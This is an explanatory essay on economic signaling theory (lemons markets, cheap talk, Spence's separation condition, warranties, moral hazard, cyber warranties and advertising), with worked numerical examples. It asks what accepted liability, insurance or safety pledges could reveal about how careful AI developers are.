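# Warranties, bonds, insurance and accepted liability as signals of quality, and what they could show about AI developers

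## How a costly promise can reveal hidden quality

In economics, a signal is an observable act from which others infer a quality they cannot see. Sellers have long used such signals. A manufacturer offers a warranty, promising to pay or repair if the product fails. A building contractor posts a performance bond, money it forfeits if it doesn't finish the work. Other firms advertise heavily, buy insurance, or agree to pay for harm that the law might not have held them liable for. Signaling theory, which dates from the early 1970s, explains when the cost of these acts lets buyers tell good sellers from bad ones and when it is only an expense.

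People outside an AI developer cannot easily check how carefully it tested a system. Much of their evidence comes from safety pledges, which are published promises about testing, safeguards or pausing that the developer pays no penalty for breaking. A developer could instead accept liability for harm its systems cause, or insure against it. Whether the public would learn more from that depends on conditions that economists first worked out for used cars and job applicants.

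### The market for lemons

Suppose two firms, one careful and one careless, sell industrial pumps that look identical. A pump is worth $1,000 to a factory, but one that fails causes $5,000 of flood damage. The careful seller's pumps fail 2% of the time and the careless seller's 10%. A factory that could tell them apart would pay up to $900 for the careful seller's pump (1,000 − 0.02 × 5,000) and up to $500 for the careless seller's (1,000 − 0.10 × 5,000). Making a pump costs the careful seller $750 and the careless seller $450, so both firms could sell at a profit if buyers were informed.

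If buyers cannot tell which firm made a pump, and half the pumps come from each firm, a pump is worth $700 on average, and no sensible factory offers more. The careful seller cannot cover its $750 cost and leaves the market. Buyers who expect this offer at most $500, and only careless pumps are sold. The careful seller can stay only if careless pumps make up no more than 37.5% of the market, the share at which the average pump is worth exactly $750.

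The two-quality setup comes from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), which explains the work behind that year's Nobel prize in economics. The economist George Akerlof made the argument earlier, about secondhand cars, in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car. The outcome in his numerical example is worse than in the pump market. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, owners value each car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that. At a price of *x*, only owners who value their cars below *x* will sell, so the average car on offer has quality *x*/2, which a buyer values at three quarters of *x*. This holds at every price, so nobody buys a car, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

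Akerlof argued that the cost of dishonesty includes the loss of honest business as well as what cheated buyers lose. He also listed institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and licensing. He did not ask what stops the seller of a lemon from offering the same guarantee as the seller of a good product.

### Why saying so is not enough

The careful seller could announce that its pumps are good. Economists call this cheap talk, meaning a statement that costs the same, usually nothing, whether it is true or false. Cheap talk is sometimes perfectly informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a company deciding whether to give an applicant named Sally a demanding job or an undemanding one. If an able Sally would be bored in the easy job and a less able Sally would be miserable in the hard one, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and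 the company can believe her. But if Sally wants the demanding job whatever her ability because it pays better, the company learns nothing from what she says.

Between these extremes, some information gets through. If Sally wants to exaggerate only a little, the company can still learn roughly how able she is by reading her claims as broad categories, provided that claiming a higher category would exaggerate more than she wants. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, found a similar pattern in millions of online bargaining interactions. Items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8% to 12% lower but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. Any seller can list a round price for free, but doing so can still signal impatience because a patient seller would not want the lower offers that come with it.

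Claims about quality lack that trade-off. Both pump makers want buyers to think they are careful, so both will say they are, and a buyer does best to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin note that people lie less than game theory suggests, so the buyer may be discarding a little information. The careful seller needs to do something that its rival would rather not copy.

### Spence's condition

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) shows when a costly act can reveal hidden quality. Its model has two groups of workers, worth 1 and 2 to an employer who cannot tell them apart. Education makes no one more productive, but a quantity *y* of it costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive workers only *y*/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches some threshold of education and 1 to everyone else, so that reaching the threshold raises a worker's pay by 1. If the threshold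 is above 1, the less productive workers will not reach it, because it would cost them more than they gain. If it is below 2, the more productive workers will, because it costs them less than they gain. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, and the employer's belief that educated workers are more productive keeps proving correct.

This is a separating outcome, in which good and bad types choose different acts, so the act reveals the type. In a pooling outcome they choose the same act and it reveals nothing. Pooling can happen because nobody signals or because everybody does, so even an expensive act can be uninformative if every seller performs it. In Spence's model, with equal numbers in each group, suppose the employer assumes low productivity for anyone below the threshold and only average productivity for anyone above it. Clearing the threshold then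 raises pay from 1 to 1.5. If the threshold is below one half, both groups clear it, because stopping short would lose them more in wages than it saved. They do so at real expense, and the employer learns nothing from it.

The condition for separation carries over to sellers. Write *G* for the gain from being believed careful, meaning the extra money a seller earns when buyers think it careful and not careless. Imitation must cost the careless seller at least that gain, and the same act must cost the careful seller less than the gain:

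cost to the careless seller ≥ *G* > cost to the careful seller

Many of the devices that matter here involve a payment that falls due if the product fails. Let *p* be the careful seller's probability of failure, *q* the careless seller's higher probability, and *w* the payment on failure. On average the promise costs the careful seller *pw* per sale and the careless seller *qw*, and the condition becomes

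*qw* ≥ *G* > *pw*

For the pumps, *p* is 0.02, *q* is 0.10, and *G* is $400, the difference between the $900 and $500 prices. The careless seller gains nothing by making the promise once 0.10 × *w* reaches $400, so the promised payment must be at least $4,000. At $4,000, the careful seller collects $900 a pump, spends $750 on manufacture and expects to pay out $80, which leaves $70. Without the promise, it could not trade at all. The condition allows any payment up to $20,000, but above $7,500 the careful seller would expect to lose money on each pump.

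These figures assume that the payment goes to someone other than the buyer. A factory that expects to receive the money will pay more for the pump, which makes imitation more tempting, so the minimum rises from $4,000 to $5,000.

A difference in costs is necessary for separation but does not guarantee it. Spence showed this by supposing that education comes only in lumps of one or three units. One unit would not deter the less productive workers, and three units would cost the more productive workers more than they gain. Similarly, if custom in the pump trade limited promises to $2,000, imitation would cost the careless seller $200 and earn it $400. Both firms would then make the promise, even though it costs the careless seller five times as much.

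### What the honest seller pays

A signal can work even if it costs an honest seller almost nothing, because the careless seller is deterred by its own expected cost. The careful seller's $80 cost adds nothing to that deterrent. If the careful seller's pumps failed only once in a thousand sales, buyers would pay up to $995 for one, and the gain from being believed careful would rise to $495. Deterring the careless seller would then take a larger promise, $4,950, but that promise would cost the careful seller only about $5 a pump.

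A signal does not have to hurt an honest sender to be believable, though people often describe the theory that way. Biologists argued for a long time over a version of this idea called the handicap principle. Amotz Zahavi proposed it in 1975 to explain displays such as the peacock's train, and it holds that animal signals are honest because they are a burden to produce. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, call the idea erroneous. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, then showed mathematically that the burden on an honest signaler does not affect whether honesty is stable. Honest signalers can lose nothing, or even gain from the signal itself, provided that exaggerating would leave a signaler worse off.

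*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) reports supporting evidence from a game played by 196 students in Budapest. A computer randomly made each sender high or low quality. The sender chose one of two meaningless symbols, and a receiver who saw only the symbol decided whether to hand over a prize worth 1,200 forints. Receivers succeeded by rewarding high-quality senders and refusing the others. In the key treatments, one symbol cost low-quality senders 1,500 forints more than the other but cost high-quality senders only 200 more, which met the separation condition (1,500 ≥ 1,200 > 200). In these treatments, 71% of choices were honest, compared with 56% when the symbol cost everyone 1,500 extra and 49% when the two symbols cost the same. Whether high-quality senders paid 100 forints for the symbol, paid nothing or received 100 made no significant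 difference.

However, the sorting was far from complete. Even in the favorable treatments, receivers made the right decision only 58% of the time. By the last rounds, more than 90% of low-quality senders were avoiding the expensive symbol, but only about 65% of high-quality senders were using it. With equal numbers of each type, a sender who used the symbol had a roughly 87% chance of being high quality, while one who did not had about a 72% chance of being low quality. A missing signal was weaker evidence than a signal because many senders who could have afforded the symbol did not use it.

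The cost that deters dishonest signals is also hard to observe, since hardly anyone incurs it in a working system. *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* (2025) points out that the cost of dishonest begging might show only if researchers forced chicks to beg at deceptive levels. Warranties pose the same difficulty. A firm that seldom pays out may have made an empty promise, or it may have made a serious one and kept its failure rate low, and its accounts alone cannot show which.

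Society also benefits when a signal costs honest sellers little. In Spence's model with two groups of equal size, employers who ignored education would pay everyone 1.5. When education separates the groups, the less productive workers earn 1 and the more productive earn 2 but spend more than 0.5 on education, so both groups are worse off than with no signaling. A payment due only on failure avoids most of this waste, because careful sellers rarely have to make it.

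### When the cost falls

The devices sellers use to signal quality differ mainly in when they impose a cost, and therefore in how that cost ends up higher for careless sellers.

| When the cost falls | Example | Cost to the careful seller | Cost to the careless seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sale, whatever happens | Advertising | The sum spent | The same sum |
| Only on failure | Warranty, accepted liability | *pw* | *qw* |
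| Posted in advance, lost on failure | Performance bond | *pw*, plus the cost of tying up *w* | *qw*, plus the cost of tying up *w* |
| In a price set by an outsider who has inspected | Insurance premium | A premium based on *p* | A premium based on *q*, or a refusal |

Money spent before the sale looks like the least promising signal. If both sellers gain the same amount, *G*, from being believed, the spending must be at least *G* to deter the careless seller and less than *G* to be worthwhile for the careful one. No sum meets both conditions, so the spending can separate the sellers only if the careful one gains more from being believed, for instance because satisfied customers come back.

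A promise to pay on failure, such as a full refund, costs a careless seller more than a careful one, as a signal of quality must, because the careless seller's products fail more often. The promise depends on someone making the seller pay. Wehrt (1998), in *Warranties*, credits the legal system with making warranties credible, and notes that low-quality firms can copy an advertising claim if nobody punishes untrue ones. A bond addresses the collection problem by taking the money first, but this ties up funds that a careful firm could have used elsewhere. Insurance provides information about quality through the insurer's inspection. If an insurer charged both pump makers the same premium, buyers would have no reason to prefer the insured firm.

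In *No Pain, No Gain* (2000), the marketing scholars Kirmani and Rao similarly distinguish signals that cost the firm money whether or not its claim is true, such as advertising, from signals that cost it money only if the claim is false, such as warranties. The second kind costs the firm nothing up front, which helps its cash flow. But Kirmani and Rao think this may also make such signals less believable, because buyers have to reason about losses that have not happened yet.

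Political scientists classify signals between states in a similar way. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) distinguishes sunk costs, installment costs that fall due later, reducible costs that the sender pays at once but can recoup over time, and "tying hands", or making a commitment that would be costly to abandon. In Quek's experiments, all four could improve credibility when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when they were low. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applied the four to AI in October 2023 and classed public commitments to test AI models as tying hands. These commitments specify no penalty, so breaking one hurts a company only if customers, investors or governments would punish it, and otherwise the commitment is cheap talk.

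Kirmani and Rao argue that any of these devices works best under four conditions. First, buyers must be unable to judge quality before they buy. Second, they must be able to judge it clearly afterwards, which can be hard even for simple products. A 1,000-hour guarantee on a light bulb carries little information, because almost nobody counts the hours. Third, buyers must understand what each kind of seller stands to gain and lose, which Kirmani and Rao concede is a lot to ask of ordinary consumers. Fourth, the seller's money must be at risk, which it is not when a fly-by-night firm offers a warranty in a country whose courts will not enforce it.

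## Warranties that pay when the product fails

A warranty costs a careless seller more than a careful one, but both can afford to offer a small one. Economists have therefore asked how generous a warranty must be before buyers can rely on it as a sign of quality, and why real warranties are usually much less generous than that.

### Why the refund has to be full

Suppose a product is worth $1,000 to a buyer if it works and nothing if it fails. The careful seller's product fails 2% of the time and the careless seller's 10%, so informed buyers would pay $980 for the first and $900 for the second. If buyers assume that any seller who promises to pay them *W* if the product fails is careful, they expect to receive 0.02*W* on average from the promise, so they pay $980 + 0.02*W*.

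The careful seller expects to pay out the same 0.02*W*, which leaves it with $980 whatever the size of the promise (ignoring production costs). A careless seller that copies the promise collects the same price but expects to pay out 0.10*W*. It nets

980 + 0.02*W* − 0.10*W* = 980 − 0.08*W*

If buyers knew it was careless, it would net $900.

| Payment on failure | Price | Careful seller nets | Imitator nets |
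|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $980 | $980 | $980 |
| $500 | $990 | $980 | $940 |
| $1,000 | $1,000 | $980 | $900 |

If the warranty pays $500, the careless seller still earns an extra $40 by imitating it. Imitation stops being profitable only when the warranty pays $1,000, the product's full price, so a warranty has to promise a full refund to deter imitation.

This threshold does not depend on the failure rates. If the careful seller's product fails with probability *p*, the careless seller's with probability *q*, and a working product is worth *V*, a careless seller who imitates the careful one gains (*q* − *p*)(*V* − *W*). This gain is positive whenever the warranty payment *W* is smaller than the buyer's loss *V*. Likewise, when the pump maker's payment went to the factory that bought the pump, it had to be $5,000, the whole cost of the flood, to deter the careless maker.

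### Spence's competing sellers

Michael Spence applied his signaling theory to warranties in *Consumer Misperceptions, Product Failure, and Producer Liability* (1977). Scheffman and Appelbaum restate and extend his model in *Product Reliability, Warranties and Producer Liability, and Advertising* (1980). A firm chooses the probability *s* that its product works, at a cost *c*(*s*) that rises faster as *s* increases, and pays *m* whenever the product fails. If buyers have no direct information about reliability, the firm improves the product until the next improvement would cost more than it saves in warranty payments, which is where *c*′(*s*) = *m*. A firm that owes $1,000 per failure will spend up to $10 a unit to cut its failure rate by one percentage point, while a firm that owes $200 will spend only up to $2. Scheffman and Appelbaum conclude that buyers without direct information are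 right to treat warranty terms as a signal of reliability.

In Spence's market, many firms compete and the better ones offer larger warranties. Buyers also differ, and they sort themselves among the firms. In the case Wehrt describes, some buyers would lose more from a failure than others, and low-quality firms serve those with little to lose while high-quality firms serve the rest. The outcome is the same as if every firm truthfully disclosed its failure rate and sold insurance against defects.

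Under full cover, a firm's cost per sale is its production cost plus its expected payout, so a firm with a less reliable product can still win business if its production cost is low enough. The careful pump maker's cost is $750 + $100 = $850 and the careless maker's is $450 + $500 = $950, so the careful maker can undercut its rival. If the careless maker could build a pump for $300, its total would be $800. It would win instead, and buyers would be better off.

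The "misperceptions" in Spence's title are a more serious problem. Suppose buyers think that every pump fails a third as often as it really does, the same degree of error as in Wehrt's illustration. They put the expected flood damage from the careless maker's pump at $167 when it is really $500. At $450 with no warranty, that pump seems to cost $617 in all. The careful maker cannot charge less than $850 with full cover or $750 without it. Buyers therefore choose the careless maker's pump, which really costs them $950 on average. Spence showed that if buyers who are indifferent to risk systematically underestimate the chance of failure, competitive firms offer no warranty, because cover costs more to provide than buyers think it is worth.

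Sellers may have little reason to correct the mistake. In Scheffman and Appelbaum's model, a competitive firm never profits from advertising that gives buyers a more accurate idea of reliability. A buyer who learns that products fail more often than expected will want a lower price or more cover. But the model leaves out reputation, and they acknowledge that concern for reputation would weaken this result.

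### Grossman and the meaning of silence

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) also concludes that a seller will offer full cover, but for a different reason. It considers a seller with no competitors, no past customers and no prospect of repeat business. Such a seller has a strong incentive to mislead buyers, but Grossman argues that it cannot do so if they think carefully about what it has chosen not to offer.

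He begins with facts that anyone can check after the sale. A seller has a box that can hold up to 100 apples and knows how many are inside. The seller may not lie but may be vague or say nothing. If the box has no label, the buyer should assume it is empty, since a seller with three apples could have raised the price by writing "at least three". If the seller promises at least six, the box contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. Buyers assume the worst quality consistent with what the seller has told them, so every seller does best to tell them everything.

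Quality is often too hard to describe or check in this way. A lawyer can't easily prove to a client that she is good, but she can charge $10,000 if she wins and only $1,000 if she loses. A manufacturer can do the same with a warranty, because both sides can see whether a product has broken down even if they could never agree on how well it was made.

The argument about apples carries over to warranties. In the refund example, any seller can charge $1,000 with a full refund, because a fully covered buyer loses nothing if the product fails and need not care who made it. Suppose a seller offers a $500 refund at a price of $989 instead. A buyer who thought the seller careful would pay up to $990, but a careful seller has no reason to make this offer, because it would net $979, compared with $980 from the full refund. A careless seller would net $939, compared with $900. The smaller refund is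 better for the seller only if its product fails more than 2.2% of the time, and at any such failure rate the buyer gets less than $989 of value, so a sensible buyer refuses. Grossman also assumes that buyers dislike risk, which gives the seller a further reason to offer full cover.

Buyers in Grossman's model need much less experience than buyers in Spence's, who must know which warranties usually go with which quality. Grossman's buyers learn from the offers a seller avoids, even if they have never seen a similar product. Grossman thought this mattered most for new products, which buyers know least about and which often have only one seller.

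However, in Grossman's outcome the careful and the careless seller make the same offer at the same price (a pooling outcome), so the buyer never finds out which kind of seller it was. The refund makes up for this, and the careless seller still bears the cost of its failures, earning $80 less on each sale. But people who get no refund, such as a neighbor whose basement floods when a pump fails, learn nothing about the seller from the warranty.

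Grossman's argument also requires that the seller know its own quality, that courts enforce the promise, and that the buyer cannot affect whether the product fails. Wehrt points out that a firm unaware of a design flaw will offer a warranty by mistake, so a warranty is at best evidence of what the seller believes. Grossman was surprised that sellers did not use warranties more. He doubted that careless buyers fully explained this, because insurers accept many risks that sellers do not. For example, he noted that insurers cover theft but burglar alarm companies do not offer this insurance to their customers.

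### Buyers who stop taking care

Later economists gave more weight to the risk that buyers would be careless. A buyer who is promised a full refund if the product fails has no reason to look after it. This is an example of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss.

Suppose the failure rates of 2% and 10% apply only if the buyer spends $30 on maintenance, and skipping it adds nine percentage points to either rate. Maintenance is worthwhile because it prevents an average loss of $90. But a buyer who will receive *W* on failure saves only 0.09 × (1,000 − *W*) by maintaining the product. Once *W* exceeds about $667, that saving is less than $30 and the buyer stops. At any smaller refund, a careless seller that buyers believe is careful nets at least $897, compared with $870 if they knew it was careless. Any refund small enough that buyers still maintain the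 product is therefore too small to deter careless sellers from imitating careful ones.

A full refund still separates the sellers in this example. The careful seller nets $890 by offering it, more than the $870 it would get if buyers took it for careless. The careless seller would net only $810 with a refund and prefers to sell without a warranty. But buyers don't maintain the careful seller's products, so 11% of them fail, compared with 10% of the careless seller's products, which buyers do maintain. Anyone who compared warranties with breakdowns would conclude that products with better cover were less reliable, even though the warranty was an accurate signal of which seller was careful.

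Tan (1988), in *Monopoly Provision of Product Warranties*, finds the same reversal in a general model of a single seller. A larger warranty gives the seller more reason to build a good product but gives the buyer less reason to take care of it. Larger warranties therefore go with fewer failures if the seller's quality matters more to reliability, and with more failures if the buyer's care matters more.

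Lutz (1989), in *Warranties as Signals under Consumer Moral Hazard*, adds unobservable buyer care to a model much like Grossman's and shows that a high-quality seller may instead signal its quality with a low warranty and a low price. So a buyer who doesn't know how quality and maintenance interact for a particular product can't assume that more cover means a better product.

Buyers' behavior may also help explain why warranties expire. Lutz and Dybvig (1989), in *Warranties, Durability, and Maintenance*, derive the best warranty when the seller chooses durability and the buyer can neglect or abuse the product. This warranty gives high cover for an initial period and none afterwards. Very high cover for a very short time would be better, except that buyers would break the product on purpose to collect.

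### Rival products and unclaimed refunds

Spence assumed many competing firms and Grossman assumed one, but many markets have a few large sellers. *Warranties as a Signal of Quality* (Gal-Or, 1989) shows through an example that warranties in such markets are perfect signals only when the products' intrinsic attributes are neither too similar nor too different. Outside that range, several separating outcomes are possible, each matching warranties to quality differently. A buyer who sees a three-year warranty may not know which of these outcomes holds, or therefore whether the better or the worse firm is offering it.

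A warranty also costs a seller only what buyers claim. In *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality*, Golding (1982), then a staff economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, examined what happens when some buyers don't claim. In his model, a firm's incentive to build a reliable product depends on the warranty payment multiplied by the share of its customers who claim.

Suppose that, in the refund example, half of all buyers never claim and the seller sets its price at $980 so that they will still buy. A careless seller that promises $1,000 on failure then expects to pay out only $50 a sale. It nets $930, which makes imitation profitable again. Deterring imitation would take a promise of $1,600, but buyers who claim would then be better off if the product failed.

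Golding found that buyers who never claim will still choose a product with a warranty. A firm that sold only to these buyers would have no reason to make a product that worked, so they rely on other customers' claims to keep quality up. They also pay for cover they don't use, which subsidizes the customers who do claim. Many combinations of warranty and quality can persist in such a market.

He then let firms decide how much trouble a claim involves. A buyer claims only if the payment, *W*, is worth more than the time, *T*, needed to collect it. If the values buyers place on their time are spread evenly, the share who claim is *W*/*T*, and the firm's incentive to build a good product depends on the payment times that share, *W*²/*T*. A firm that doubles the payment and quadruples the time leaves that incentive unchanged but halves the number of people who claim. Making claims easier costs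 firms nothing in this model, but competition does not lead them to do it, because a new firm can always win customers by offering a bigger payment that is harder to collect.

Golding argues that firms with established names are different because they lose repeat customers if they treat claims badly. His example is Sears, then a leading American retailer. He argues that the store's reputation was the real guarantee of a "Sears' best" product's quality, and that an unknown firm could not take Sears' customers by offering a better warranty.

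### What warranties leave out

Actual warranties rarely offer the full refund described in the theory. *Efficient Remedies for Breach of Warranty* (Chapman and Meurer 1989) reports that they almost always promise repair or replacement. In one survey of industrial manufacturers, 87.2% of warranties covered replacing defective parts and 70.8% covered the expense of repair. Refunds are uncommon outside satisfaction guarantees and retailers' own policies. Consumer warranties also generally exclude consequential damages (losses that follow from the failure, such as a flooded factory), but sellers cannot contract out of liability for physical injury to the buyer.

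These limits make a warranty a much weaker signal of quality. If the careless pump maker promised only a new pump, each failure would cost it $450, or an average of $45 per pump sold. It would readily make that promise, because passing for careful would let it charge about $400 more per pump.

Even limited warranties can be expensive. Chapman and Meurer cite a survey of 369 industrial warranties in which 40% of firms spent at least 2% of revenue on warranties. But warranty spending shows only that a firm has paid for failures.

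Time limits further reduce what a warranty covers. Wehrt notes that many warranties last one year, although household durables often last more than ten. Reilly (2025), in *The Unconscionably Short Warranty*, gives the example of a manufacturer that warrants a vehicle for five years or 60,000 miles, whichever comes first. The buyer pays for any repairs needed after that. Reilly reports that consumer advocates have tried, with some success, to have US courts set aside such limits as unconscionable.

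Companies that sell extra cover create some of the pressure toward short warranties. *Why Do We Observe Minimal Warranties?* argues that when buyers take out extended warranties from an independent insurer, the manufacturer's own warranty costs rise, so it has a reason to offer less cover. *Crossed signals*, a field study of household appliances and consumer electronics at a major retailer, indicates that stores tend to promote brands with shorter warranties, because buyers of those brands are more likely to buy an extended service contract. A manufacturer that uses a long warranty to signal quality may therefore get less promotion from stores.

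Warranties can benefit buyers even when they don't signal quality. If reading the terms is too much work, buyers cannot use them to judge quality before a purchase. *A reexamination of the "lemons" market* (1986) models this situation and finds that firms still offer warranties, and that buyers are often better off, and never worse off, than they would be if warranties worked as signals.

### Priest's rival theory

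The legal scholar George Priest proposed in *A Theory of the Consumer Product Warranty* (1981) that warranties should be understood as contracts that divide the work of keeping a product useful, not as signals. The manufacturer takes on the repairs and insurance that it can provide more cheaply than the buyer, and the buyer takes on the rest. Economists call this the investment theory of warranties, because each side invests in making the product last.

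On this view, the theory predicts exclusions wherever the buyer can prevent a loss or insure against it at lower cost, so an exclusion is not a sign of poor quality. A refrigerator maker might exclude commercial use because a restaurant opens the door far more often than a family does, and families would otherwise pay for the restaurant's repairs. The patterns that Wehrt describes fit the theory fairly well. Warranties commonly exclude aggressive use and skipped maintenance, and cover often ends if the owner opens the casing. Internal parts that the owner cannot reach often have longer cover.

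Wehrt objects to Priest's rule of assigning each risk to either the manufacturer or the owner, because many risks depend on both. Whether a car engine fails, for example, depends on how the manufacturer adjusts it and how the owner drives. Full cover would remove the owner's reason to be careful, and no cover would remove the manufacturer's. Partial cover gives both some incentive, but Priest's rule does not predict it.

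Priest's theory and signaling theory can both be true of the same warranty, but they predict different things about competing brands. If warranties signal quality, the more reliable brand should usually offer more cover. If warranties only divide responsibilities, two brands of the same appliance should offer similar cover, since buyers can do much the same things to prevent a breakdown whichever brand they own.

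### Whether better products carry better warranties

The evidence on this prediction is mixed. Wiener (1985), in *Are Warranties Accurate Signals of Product Reliability?*, compared warranty terms with reliability ratings in the magazine *Consumer Reports* and found a relationship for several classes of consumer goods. But Tan lists four studies from 1981 to 1985, including Priest's, that found quality correlated only weakly, and not always positively, with warranty cover or price.

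Weak correlations count against Spence's version of the theory, in which better firms offer larger warranties. They count less against Grossman's version, which predicts that all sellers offer the same full cover and so implies no correlation. The rarity of full cover is a bigger problem for that version. Buyers' carelessness also makes the correlations hard to interpret, because it can hide a real difference in quality or even make it appear reversed, as in the maintenance example. A better test would measure how often products fail under identical use.

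Other researchers have studied whether buyers treat warranties as signals of quality, rightly or not. Boulding and Kirmani (1993), in *A Consumer-Side Experimental Examination of Signaling Theory*, set out conditions under which a longer warranty might raise, lower or leave unchanged a buyer's opinion of quality. In two studies by Purohit and Srivastava, people ignored the warranty when a manufacturer with a poor reputation sold directly to them or through a similarly regarded retailer, but took it into account when the same manufacturer sold through a well-regarded retailer. Buyers seem to consider who will honor a warranty before they consider how much it is worth.

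A guarantee may also work because some sellers dislike breaking their word. *Satisfaction Guaranteed* (Andreoni, 2018) reports experiments in which sellers could cheat buyers but could also choose to offer a satisfaction guarantee. These guarantees restored profitable trade with only minor legal or reputational enforcement. The penalty could be small because many people already preferred to be honest. Spence's condition leaves out this preference, since it assumes that a seller will make any false promise that is profitable.

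### Guarantees in online marketplaces

Online marketplaces let researchers compare guarantees with reputation, because past buyers rate sellers in public. If a guarantee fully protected buyers and they trusted it, they would have little reason to pay more to a seller with good ratings. *Can Warranties Substitute for Reputations?* (Roberts 2011) tested this with data from an online tractor auction market that promised buyers their money back. The guarantee did not replace seller reputation, either in setting prices or in making a sale more likely. Roberts thinks the most likely explanations are that buyers were slow to respond to the guarantee and doubted that the marketplace would reimburse them for fraud.

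Even if buyers had trusted the guarantee, they could not have used it to tell honest sellers from dishonest ones, because the marketplace made the same promise on behalf of every seller. Grossman had similarly argued that insurance carries information about quality only if the terms vary from seller to seller, or if an insurer knows the sellers well enough to charge them different prices.

*Warranty, Seller Reputation, and Buyer Experience* (Che, Katayama and colleagues, 2020) studied warranties that did vary between listings. It used data from 9,005 used-car auctions on eBay from November 2014 to October 2016 and another 1,439 from the summer of 2018. To isolate the warranty's effect, it compared listings with and without a warranty from the same seller, for cars of the same body type and with similar starting prices. Cars with a warranty sold for more. The premium was smaller for sellers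 with better reputations, which suggests that warranties and reputation partly substitute for each other. For private sellers, the premium fell by 0.15 percentage points for each 1% increase in the seller's feedback score. Professional dealers gained less from a warranty than private sellers did, and experienced buyers paid a smaller premium for one.

We would expect this pattern if warranties reassure buyers who know little about a seller. However, the study measured what buyers paid, not whether the cars with warranties broke down less. Some listings also mentioned manufacturer warranties, which would be worth money to a buyer even if they showed nothing about the seller. Che and colleagues cite one earlier study that found a significant premium for cars on eBay and another that found none for comic books.

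### Warranties on security software

Software companies usually disclaim responsibility for the harm that follows when their products fail. Since 2014, though, various security vendors have promised to pay customers if their products fail to prevent an attack. *Lemons and Liability* (Woods, 2023) treats these cyber warranties as firms voluntarily accepting liability to escape a market for lemons. Customers find security products hard to compare, so a signal of quality would be useful. *Cyber-Warranties as a Quality Signal for Information Security Products* (Woods and Simpson) points out that losses from attacks are partly random, so a company may go years without a serious breach despite poor protection, or suffer a breach in its first month despite good protection.

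Woods and Moore, in *Cyber warranties* (2020), examined the terms of 15 cyber warranties and concluded that they transferred little risk from customers to vendors. Only one kind, cyber-incident warranties, covered the customer's own costs from an attack, according to a digest of the paper, Vumetric's *On Cyber Warranties* (2020). The terms were also ambiguous about the customer's duties and the excluded events, according to the extracts in Schneier on Security's *On Cyber Warranties* (2020), so a customer could not be sure what the vendor would pay for. Standard terms would make warranties easier to compare, but Woods and Moore note that they would also hinder new and varied products.

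Woods and Moore did not study prices, which they say limits what their analysis can show. A vendor with an ineffective product might charge more to cover its expected payouts. In the refund example, an imitator that promises a full refund cannot make up for its refunds by charging more, because no buyer will pay more than $1,000. A vendor that offers only narrow cover has much less to recoup through a higher price.

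The payment record is also hard to interpret. In 2022 George Kurtz, the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, said that it had not paid any claims in the four years since it announced its breach warranty. Coalition, which sells cyber insurance and so has an interest in persuading companies that a vendor's warranty is no substitute for a policy, calls this proof that such warranties are largely marketing. But an excellent product would also produce no claims. To tell the difference, an outsider would need to know how many customers had suffered attacks and why those attacks fell outside the warranty. Coalition also quotes Woods, who has worked for the company, on vendors that withdrew a warranty after customers had paid extra for it. A careless vendor risks little by offering a warranty that it can cancel before most failures appear.

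Woods and Moore nevertheless reject the view that cyber warranties are pure marketing. They think the warranties' most valuable feature is that they discourage vendors from exaggerating what their products can do. A vendor that advertises complete protection has to list the attacks it won't pay for, and customers can compare that list with the advertising. What an exclusion suggests about the product depends on whether the customer could have prevented the loss more cheaply than the vendor, and the same is true of indemnities on AI products. If a vendor refuses to pay when the customer failed to install an update, the exclusion fits Priest's division of labor. If it refuses to pay for attacks the product is supposed to stop, Grossman's buyer would assume that the vendor expects those attacks to succeed.

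## Advertising and other money spent before the sale

Unlike a warranty, advertising costs the seller money even if the product never fails, and much of it gives buyers no facts about the product. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts thought the main message of many campaigns was simply "We are spending an astronomical amount of money on this ad campaign" (quoted in Hertzendorf 1996, *A Game Theory Model of Celebrity Endorsements*). It's not obvious why a sensible buyer would care how much a seller spends on advertising.

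### Nelson's argument

Phillip Nelson gave the best-known answer in *Advertising as Information* (1974). It concerns experience goods, products whose quality a buyer can judge only by using them. A seller can make false claims about such a product as easily as true ones, but buyers can also see that the seller has paid to advertise. If a campaign costs more than one round of sales would bring in, only a seller whose customers will come back can expect to recover the money, and customers come back to products they liked. Buyers can therefore learn something from an advertisement with no content if it was obviously expensive. The same reasoning could extend to other visible up-front costs, such as a celebrity's fee or the cost to an AI developer of delaying a training run.

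Bagwell (2003), in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, lists three reasons Nelson gave for expecting sellers of better products to advertise more. Efficient firms gain most from extra customers, and they can also afford to offer a better deal. Firms aim their advertisements at the people most likely to want the product, so anyone who sees one can infer that the product may suit them. Advertisements also remind people of their past experiences with a product, which helps the seller only if those experiences were good. Later economists dropped memory from the argument but kept the link with repeat business. In their models, a first sale is worth more to a seller of good products because more of its customers will buy again.

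### How much a seller must spend

Suppose a seller earns $100,000 on first sales if customers believe it is careful, whether or not it is. Customers then find out how good the product is, and their repeat purchases earn a careful seller another $300,000 and a careless seller nothing. A careless seller that spends $100,000 or more on advertising cannot make a profit, while a careful seller still profits if it spends less than $400,000. Customers who see a seller spend an amount between those two sums can therefore infer that it is careful.

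The result depends on when customers learn about quality:

| What happens after the first sale | Most the careful seller would spend | Most the careless seller would spend | Spending that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers learn the quality, then buy again | $400,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 to $400,000 |
| A third of the careless seller's customers learn in time | $400,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 to $400,000 |
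| All customers buy again before they learn | $400,000 | $400,000 | None |
| Nobody buys again | $100,000 | $100,000 | None |

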